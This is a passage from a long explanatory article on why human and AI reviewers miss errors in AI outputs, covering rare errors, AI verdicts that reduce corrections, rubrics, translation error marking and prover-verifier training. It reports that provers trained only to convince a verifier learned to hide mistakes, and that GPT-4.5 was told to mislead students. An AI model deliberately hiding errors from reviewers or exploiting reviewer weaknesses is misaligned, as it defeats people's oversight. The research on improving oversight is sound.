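Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an idea the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, making the next approval even easier to give without thinking.

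The second step is plausible because the same process turns raters' shortcuts into model behaviour, but Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and do not measure it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

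Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives the objection some support. After the first three tasks, participants learned how they had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted. Most people approving an agent's work never get a report of the errors they let through.

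### When errors are rare

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

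Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop looking sooner. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless item changes little. Some misses also come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that these misses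 are easy to reduce.

Rarity differs from substitution because the reviewer is still looking for the right thing. In the earlier model of a rating, substitution lowers *a*, the weight on the target attribute. Rarity raises the amount of suspicion a reviewer needs before objecting, without changing *a*.

The effects of danger being rare and of judging by familiarity can add up. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for sound requests and 3 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the reviewer objects whenever suspicion exceeds 1.52, they miss 7% of the dangerous requests. If danger is rare and the reviewer raises the threshold to 2.48, they miss 30%. Now suppose another reviewer judges requests by how familiar they look. Dangerous requests look only slightly less familiar than sound ones, so this reviewer's suspicion averages 1 for them.

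| Reviewer | Missed with the lower threshold | Missed with the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether the request is safe | 7% | 30% |
| Judges whether it looks familiar | 70% | 93% |

The higher threshold reduces objections to sound requests from about 6% to under 1%. That may be a good trade when a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, but not when a wrongly approved request could delete a database.

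In Anthropic's test, testers saw a single dangerous command. When it came after more than 50 ordinary ones, they missed it about 95% of the time. The miss rate was 30% in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, where people at least knew what they were looking for, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's result.

Feedback seems to matter too. Caruso and colleagues review studies in which the prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, because after a long run of harmless items they expected another. Without feedback, the effect often shrank or disappeared. In some classification tasks it reversed, and people stretched the category to include milder cases. Users of agents regularly get a kind of feedback, since most of the commands they approve work. Moderators hear from an auditor about only a few of their decisions, so they might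 instead start to remove milder posts as real attacks become rarer.

A single success may be enough to make reviewers less careful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the result gives employers a reason to plant known errors regularly, since the effect of one reminder may not last long.

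## When the reviewer sees an AI's verdict first

An AI assistant may help an overloaded reviewer, but its verdict also gives the reviewer a new easy attribute to judge in place of the claim. At the clinic, a second model could check the methotrexate dose in the chatbot's answer and show the reviewer its verdict. Deciding whether that verdict sounds plausible takes less time than looking up the dose, and a reviewer who stops there may feel that someone has already checked.

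The clinic would have the assistant's verdict even without a reviewer, so the reviewer is useful mainly for correcting the assistant's errors. An assistant can raise a reviewer's average accuracy and still lead the reviewer to correct fewer of its errors. In a similar case, radiologists overlooked cancers that an AI system had left unmarked.

### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

In the largest test of this, by Shi and colleagues, raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, they decided whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was lying, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Other items tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of help, both adapted from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026).

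As one kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three possible answers with a short rationale for each, and the rater chose the final answer. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help raters notice when the model's top answer was wrong. They shuffled the list and hid the model's confidence so that raters could not simply pick that one.

The other kind divided the task into subtasks. Gemini 3 Flash answered each subtask several times. If its answers mostly agreed, the rater saw the answer already filled in and could edit it. If they didn't, the rater had to answer. The model then combined everything into a final response for the rater to review.

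The table compares panels of three raters with and without help. "The model" means Sonnet for the candidate lists and Gemini for the subtasks, each working without a person.

| Kind of help | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

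With the lists of candidate answers, panels corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors but made about 190 fewer mistakes on items that Sonnet got right. Some of the errors they missed were in safety checks. Panels wrongly approved 10.3% of one set of detailed unsafe plans when they worked alone, 18.8% when they had candidate answers, and 15.1% when they had subtasks.

Shuffling the candidates did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging whether a model was lying, and 16% when judging which reply a user had preferred. Picking at random from three answers would have been right a third of the time.

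Raters could not see the ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. Shi and colleagues did not test why raters chose the wrong answer. These may have been hard items, on which people and models tend to choose the same wrong answer. Sonnet may also have written a more persuasive rationale for the answer it ranked highest, which would have led raters who compared rationales to choose that answer.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when laws or medical guidance treat groups of people differently, but the candidate lists lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. Sonnet could not search the web while writing the lists, and raters may have chosen among its guesses when they would otherwise have looked up the answer, though nobody recorded how many raters searched. If so, they were judging which candidate looked best instead of finding the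 answer, much as radiologists seemed to do when GPT-4 gave them a list of five diagnoses.

The model was supposed to leave the subtasks it was unsure of for people to do, but it often left none. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. A model can also replace the question with a different one when it divides up the task. According to Shi and colleagues, the subtask method failed completely at detecting deception in Xu and colleagues' earlier study because the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

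Shi and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons as causal. They collected the judgements in separate studies over a month, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. All the unassisted judgements of agents' plans came from 11 people, who may have been unusually good at spotting danger. The table also shows the errors the model made working alone, which may differ from what a rater saw on a given day.

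Small choices in data processing affected the results. The researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers to the cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers from people who had subtasks. Fixing this removed most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions. The drop in corrections is probably real, because it is large and appears with both kinds of help, but its exact size is uncertain.

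### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

An assistant can also give reviewers material for judging the claim themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on a fact-checking task. The task used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with gold labels from high-quality human raters. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, so the researchers could show people any part of its work and hide the rest.

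They focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence in its verdict was lowest. It was right on only 60.5% of these, while people working alone were right on about 69%. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated these and some other low-confidence sentences with different kinds of help or none. The table shows how help changed their accuracy on the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
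|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Search results alone | No clear change | No clear change |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing evidence without reasoning or a verdict worked best, and was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy overall. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and stayed about the same where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

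People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were even more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%. But they did so much worse when it was wrong that their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. If overall accuracy stayed near 69%, they must have been right on only about 44% of the sentences the AI got wrong. Seeing the explanation did not keep them from being misled by wrong verdicts, although the interface warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken.

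Jain and colleagues describe evidence as the only help that was useful when the AI was right and harmless when it was wrong. The statistics are less decisive, because a verdict alone also helped when it was right, and the harm it did when wrong fell just short of statistical significance. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate harm. The contrast between evidence and a full explanation is better supported than finer distinctions, such as the one between evidence and a verdict alone.

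Evidence might work better because a reviewer who sees only quotations still has to compare them with the claim, whereas a verdict lets them finish the task without thinking about it. The AI does the slow work of searching and leaves the judgment to the reviewer. It may still choose misleading quotations, or the reviewer may see that there are quotations and check no further, as people did with citations in chatbots' answers.

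A verdict can also make reviews worse by reducing the effort people put into them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran another online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. Yet they put in less effort when the AI was confident, so people can check less because of an AI's verdict even when they distrust the AI.

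In a later round with the same pool of people, showing evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute this improvement to practice, though some of it could also come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, a company that tests an assistant on new staff cannot assume it will still help them once they have learned the job.

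### Critiques and debates

A critique points to specific faults in an output that the reviewer can check. The best-known experiment, by McAleese and colleagues in 2024, tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. According to Shi and colleagues, individual people performed better with the critic than on their own, but no better than the critic alone. Jain and colleagues add that more comprehensive critics also tend to invent more problems.

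Checking an invented fault takes the reviewer some time, but they can usually discover that it isn't there. An error that the critic misses is more dangerous if the reviewer takes silence as approval. For example, a critique of the methotrexate answer might mention an incomplete citation but not the daily dose. The reviewer could then correct the citation, believe the problems were fixed, and send the answer. None of the experiments described here measured how often this happens with text, but the unmarked cancers on mammograms suggest that it could happen.

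In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each model will expose the other's mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested a very short version, in which people saw one complete case for calling a sentence accurate and another for calling it inaccurate. Seeing both cases seems to have prevented the over-reliance that a single case produced, but people did only about as well as they had without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only evidence. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments.

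This was a single exchange in which neither side could answer the other, so it is a weak test of longer debates. Earlier experiments had mixed results, which Jain and colleagues summarise as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. That would be true of a judge who has not read a long document, but perhaps not of a fact-checker who can search the same web pages as the models. A debate also gives people another easy question to answer, which is whose argument sounds better.

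### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people can learn to ignore an unreliable assistant after seeing enough of its mistakes, provided someone tells them the right answers.

In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and got 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and could change their answer after each discussion. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group, and students learned the right answer after each of these discussions.

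On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right in all four earlier discussions, 80% if it had been right in half, and 61% if it had been wrong every time. The students in the last group knew about its errors. They rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.0 among students whose model had always been right.

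The 61% figure overstates how gullible the students were. Jones and colleagues chose a fifth question that the student had felt unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The model also argued for the right answer in about half of these cases, regardless of its record, so agreeing with it was not always a mistake. On the earlier questions, which students had felt sure about, the always-wrong model's success rate at persuading them had fallen from 56% to 35% as they learned of its errors.

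Students had good reason to trust a model that had answered all four earlier questions correctly, even when it was wrong on the fifth. When such a model argued for a false answer, it persuaded the student in 23 cases out of 24, though 24 is a small sample. The discussions also did not make students more accurate on the fifth question. They were right 51% of the time before and 47% after.

When later experiments removed the feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, the overall figures were 21% and 67%, respectively. These are lower than in the first experiment, perhaps partly because some later experiments ended with a question that people had felt sure about. People relied heavily on an assistant from the start, rather than gradually building up trust as it proved reliable,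 and only evidence of its errors made them more cautious.

The researchers told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and let it say false things, so these rates are probably higher than for an ordinary assistant that makes unintentional mistakes. They also told the students only that their "advisor" might be wrong. But most reviewers are like the people who got no feedback, so an assistant that is often wrong may seem as reliable to them as a good one. Reviewers need feedback based on gold labels because they can't judge an assistant's accuracy from its fluency.

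### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

The source of a verdict can matter even when its content doesn't change. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, and asked what mark the work deserved.

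The mark was always wrong, and the exercise came with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version, the student had four right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, so the experiment tested their willingness to overrule a wrong mark more than their ability to spot one.

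Teachers who saw the harsh mark ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair one when the harsh mark was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 points when it was labeled as an AI's. That difference is about 14%, and Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Only the label differed, so this is automation bias in the strict sense, though the effect is modest. Teachers stayed well short of the fair mark of 8 even when the harsh mark was labeled as a colleague's, so much of the error came from anchoring on any suggested mark.

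Goulas and colleagues did not find that an AI label pushed teachers the other way, toward rejecting good advice or overcorrecting small errors out of distrust. That would also mean judging the source instead of the work. In the lenient version, teachers ended up 1.93 points from the fair mark with a colleague's suggestion and 1.81 with an AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The experiment also can't show whether teachers would change a correct mark because it came from an AI, since none of the suggested marks was right.

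The reason for the difference between harsh and lenient marks is unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and attribute more than half of the effect to how able and responsible the AI seemed. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its greater ability. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

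### Letting models do the reviewing

If people add few corrections after seeing a model's verdict, an organisation might ask why it needs them. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly, well above both individual people in the first round and their majority vote (80.6%).

King and Worthington (2026) argue in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI outperforms people at a much harder kind of reviewing. They used 124 draft papers that academics had submitted to a Harvard service, which pays outside experts well for detailed, constructive comments. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5, a different company's model, then compared each of the 134 human reviews with Claude's review of the same paper.

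King and Worthington report that the judge ranked the AI's review higher in 87–100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. They also found that the AI reviews had no invented sources and about a third the rate of incorrect claims found in the human reviews. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs without knowing which reviews were the AI's. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors also preferred the AI in the large majority of cases.

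These results are impressive, since 88% of the paper authors who answered a survey had rated their human review as high or very high quality. But a judge can more easily assess whether a review sounds thorough than whether it identifies the problems that matter in the paper. For the main ranking, GPT-5.5 saw the two reviews without the paper, so it could not check whether their criticisms were true. Dolan reports that when the judge also had the paper, it still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The judge could then have checked the criticisms, but as with human reviewers, having the paper does not prove that it did.

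Showing reviewers an AI's verdict first is worrying because surface features mislead model graders too. GPT-4 overrated models that imitated ChatGPT, and reward models overrated answers with padding and jargon.

King and Worthington acknowledge that AI judges can prefer text by other AI models and overrate reviews that are fluent but generic. To test for these biases, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. They also had the judge compare each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same review both times. This stops a preference for whichever review comes first from deciding a win, but it wouldn't stop a consistent preference for a certain style.

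The lower rate of incorrect claims is more persuasive than the rankings because it measures whether the reviews were accurate. It doesn't show whether they found the most serious flaws, since a review can make twenty accurate points and miss the error that invalidates the paper. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether papers improved after revision. The editors' judgements help, but there were only ten pairs. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports other scholars' criticisms that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects and that the sample contained little qualitative work. He still accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them on his own drafts.

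King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons that had conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria for 40 manuscripts. On balance, an author who wants comments on a quantitative draft would probably benefit from asking a current model, but the evidence is weaker for letting a model decide alone whether a paper is sound.

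A judge from a different company is also less independent than it seems. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's (a correlation of .60) than a model's errors did with those of a panel of unassisted people (.41). On 12.7% of all items, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

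Nobody has a dependable way to tell whether to rely on the person or the model in a given case. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and person-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below using whichever of the two was more accurate. Xu and colleagues combined the two and gained only 0.4 points over AI alone.

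Jain and colleagues did better by sending people only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and accepting its verdict on the rest. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3% when panels of people judged those sentences without help, and to 91.3% when they had evidence. This keeps the workload manageable and uses people's judgement where it is better than the AI's. But the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person saw, which is more than half of all its errors. Better human review of the doubtful sentences cannot catch those errors, because the AI was confident about them.

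## Splitting a claim into parts that must be checked

A reviewer who gives one verdict on a whole answer can base it on whatever stands out. One remedy is to ask smaller questions instead, ones that reviewers can't answer by judging the style, such as whether a drug reference lists the same dose as the answer. Reviewers can list an answer's statements and check each one, mark errors where they occur, or score the answer against written criteria. Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check.

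### A medical answer in eight statements

Suppose the clinic's chatbot drafts this reply: "Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis by calming the immune system. Adults usually start on 7.5 mg by mouth, once a day. You will need regular blood tests, because the drug can affect your liver and blood cells. Folic acid can reduce side effects such as nausea."

A reviewer asked to rate the reply from 1 to 5 might well give it a 4, because it is clear and most of it is right. To check each claim, the reviewer first rewrites the reply as statements that each make sense alone. For each statement, they look for a passage in a trusted source, then record the passage and whether it supports the statement. Annotators in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) likewise chose evidence sentences for each claim before scoring how well the evidence supported it.

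| Statement | Drug reference |
|---|---|
| 1. Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis | Supports |
| 2. It works by calming the immune system | Supports |
| 3. Adults with rheumatoid arthritis usually start on 7.5 mg by mouth | Supports |
| 4. Adults with rheumatoid arthritis take it once a day | Contradicts (once a week) |
| 5. Patients taking it need regular blood tests | Supports |
| 6. It can affect the liver | Supports |
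| 7. It can affect blood cells | Supports |
| 8. Folic acid can reduce side effects such as nausea | Supports |

Seven of the eight statements are right, so averaging the verdicts would give the reply a score of 88%, which is no more alarming than a rating of 4 out of 5. The list is more useful than the rating because it shows where the error is and lets the clinic block any reply with a wrong dose or interval.

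The result also depends on how someone splits the text. If statements 3 and 4 stay together, a reviewer who finds "7.5 mg" in the reference may approve both without noticing the word "weekly". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that an automatic checker similarly accepted multipart statements on partial evidence. But splitting can also remove a condition that was in the original sentence. If statement 4 becomes "adults take methotrexate once a day", it no longer mentions arthritis, and a paper about a cancer regimen would support it. Annotators for *MedScore* (2025), a study of how language models split medical answers, looked for claims that had lost a condition in this way.

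Splitting takes time too. Even with a list of facts drafted by Gemini 3 Pro, annotators for *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) needed an average of 35.7 seconds per sentence to correct it, plus 48.2 seconds to settle disagreements. At 35.7 seconds per sentence, one person would spend nearly two and a half minutes splitting the four-sentence reply before checking anything. A hurried clinic could check only the statements about dose and interval, which would at least base the choice on how much harm an error would do.

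Software can do some of the checking when a claim is about numbers. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

### Marking errors in translations

The best-developed method of this kind comes from translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a reviewer reads a translation beside its source, highlights each error, and labels it with a severity and a category, such as accuracy or fluency. A formula then adds up the errors to produce the overall score, so the reviewer doesn't give one.

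In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave most major errors 5 penalty points and most minor ones 1. Reviewers marked at most five errors per segment, typically a sentence, and a segment too garbled to analyse got 25 points. Under this formula, "once a day" in the chatbot's reply would add 5 points, which good writing could not offset, but five clumsy phrases would add as many. Many versions of MQM have a "critical" grade above major. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its meaning depends on the context, but a clinic would probably want to keep it.

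The researchers applied MQM to translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked errors in ten sets of translations, two or three of which were written by people. Other professionals and crowdworkers gave the same translations an overall score from 0 to 6. The table shows where the human translations ranked under each method.

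| Human translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowdworkers, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, A | Not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

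The professionals who marked errors ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the original raters had put two of the human translations last. One of those two was a paraphrase that linguists wrote to differ as much as possible from an existing translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. If so, the crowdworkers were judging how closely a translation followed the source's wording instead of how well it kept the source's meaning.

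However, professionals who only gave overall scores also ranked every human translation first. Most of the change in ranking therefore came from using professionals, not from having them mark errors. The original Chinese-to-English raters were also at a disadvantage because they compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese text.

Marking errors changed the scores of individual segments, where the professionals' two methods agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of about .5). The researchers recommend marking errors, using a method called MQM, to compare systems of similar quality. But they judged the other methods against MQM, so the study cannot show independently that MQM was right where the methods disagreed.

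Asking people to mark errors also doesn't guarantee that they look carefully. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had a new group use MQM to mark English-to-German translations that other professionals had already marked. The earlier group had found an average of 3.37 errors per segment, and the new group found 0.53. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the different annotators. They also replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." The MQM annotators marked only 76% of these planted errors.

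The same study tested a simpler method. Annotators mark errors as major or minor, without a category, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. This took a typical annotator 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for MQM, and agreed equally well with the earlier MQM ranking of systems. The annotators marked only 56% of the planted errors, but they gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 78% under MQM. Their overall scores also ranked the systems better than a formula based on the errors they had marked. So an overall judgment can be useful if people make it after looking for errors.

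One pass is often not enough. In Riley, Deutsch and colleagues' *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators who reviewed their own error annotations deleted about a tenth of them and added 30% to 41% more. This is more encouraging than the experiments with trick problems, in which a second look corrected few mistakes. The difference may be that translators who reread a text can find errors they had simply overlooked.

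### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria written before the review. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, each criterion has a positive or negative point value. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the reviewer records whether the answer meets each criterion. A rubric for the methotrexate question might award 10 points for stating that patients take the drug once a week and 5 for warning that it can harm an unborn baby, and deduct 10 for recommending a daily dose. The chatbot's reply would score −10, no matter how well written it is.

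Reviewers agree well on criteria that leave little to interpret. Two people who graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams agreed on 94.5% of 200 yes-or-no criteria, according to *BLUEX v2* (2026). In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts with about ten years' experience agreed on 81.1% of judgments about financial reports. Agreement is lower on vaguer criteria. When raters scored students' economics answers in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), their agreement was .680 on a formal criterion but .173 on argumentation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

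Doctors often disagree too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors and found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged criteria to be met 77% of the time. Two doctors answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the rubric left much room for opinion.

Few of these disagreements arose because some doctors were stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the patient's question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Better information about the patient might therefore help more than a stricter rubric, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

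Agreement doesn't show that a rubric helps people find the better answer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics help, with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate responses to each task. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each response against a rubric written by legal experts; for others, they chose the better of two responses.

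| Method | Median time | How often the response meant to be better won |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one response with a rubric | 4.7 minutes | 54.2% |
| Choosing between two responses | 1.9 minutes | 66.9% |

Rubrics took more than twice as long as choosing directly and barely beat chance. But the better responses also tended to be longer, which may have helped the lawyers when they chose directly. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which response was longer and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that effect, the 66.9% for choosing directly would fall to about 56%, close to the result for rubrics. That adjustment may be too large, since a better legal analysis often needs more space, and the researchers made no similar adjustment to the rubric scores.

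The rubrics may also have measured the wrong things. Two responses of different quality received the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. The researchers varied depth, precision and nuance, which are hard to write down as criteria, and did not add factual errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence against assuming that a rubric measures overall quality, but it doesn't show whether a rubric would help lawyers catch more false statements.

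More structure does not always help AI graders either. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that models graded open-ended answers less accurately when they judged criteria separately than when they applied the rubric as a whole.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Reviewers can also catch more errors if the answer is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models for this on school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them.

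In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded it in one role for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the other for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the next round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included these deceptive solutions, to make it harder to fool. They hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

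To test this, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors were paid for completing the work and did not learn whether they were right. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow. According to OpenAI, hurried reviewers made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. With the prover-verifier method, reviewers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, although the model now solved many more problems.

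RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more correct, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by tying the reward to known answers. They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In a pilot with ten reviewers, which they consider possibly flawed, people did not get significantly better at judging this prover's solutions, and they got worse at judging the deliberately wrong ones as training went on. The method can therefore also produce a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

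*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution to be easier to check, without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, whereas their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. But they used small, older models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

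The clinic would have trouble using either method, because both need many questions with known answers. A reviewer can also check each step of a school maths calculation from what is on the page, but would need a drug reference to confirm the dosing interval, however the chatbot worded its reply.

### True statements that mislead

Every statement in a text can be true while the text as a whole gives a false impression. Suppose a patient stopped taking methotrexate and her joint pain then came back. The summary "Her joint pain came back. She stopped taking methotrexate" contains the same two facts but suggests that the drug had failed. A reviewer who checked each sentence against her records would approve both.

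In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a language model retell each summary with the events in a misleading order, then used automatic checkers to compare the true and misleading versions with the source. A checker that used GPT-4o mini to verify each fact separately rated the true version higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same model did so 64% of the time when it judged the whole text.

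The study used older models and did not test whether human reviewers make the same mistake. But the checker's failure comes from its design, because a list of separate facts doesn't record their order. Zheng and colleagues improved on such checkers by more than 8% by also verifying the sequence of events. Other misleading impressions are harder to check for. *SoK* points out that readers may infer more from a claim than its premises support, even when the claim follows logically from them.

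### Statements that are missing

The list of eight statements doesn't show that the chatbot left out the risk to an unborn baby. An omission leaves nothing on the page to check, which is also why clinicians often miss omissions in AI drafts.

Translators can handle omissions better because they have the source text. Omissions made up 8.6% of the errors that Freitag and colleagues' professionals marked in the Chinese-to-English translations, and 61% of those omissions were major. No source shows everything a chatbot's reply should contain, but a rubric can partly fill that role. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it counted, 70% described content that an answer should include. A language model did the grading, so the study doesn't show how many omissions people would catch with the same rubrics.

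A rubric reveals only the omissions its writer thought of. A warning about pregnancy belongs in any rubric for answers about methotrexate, but few writers would foresee a patient who mentions an antibiotic that interacts with the drug.

### Who chooses the parts

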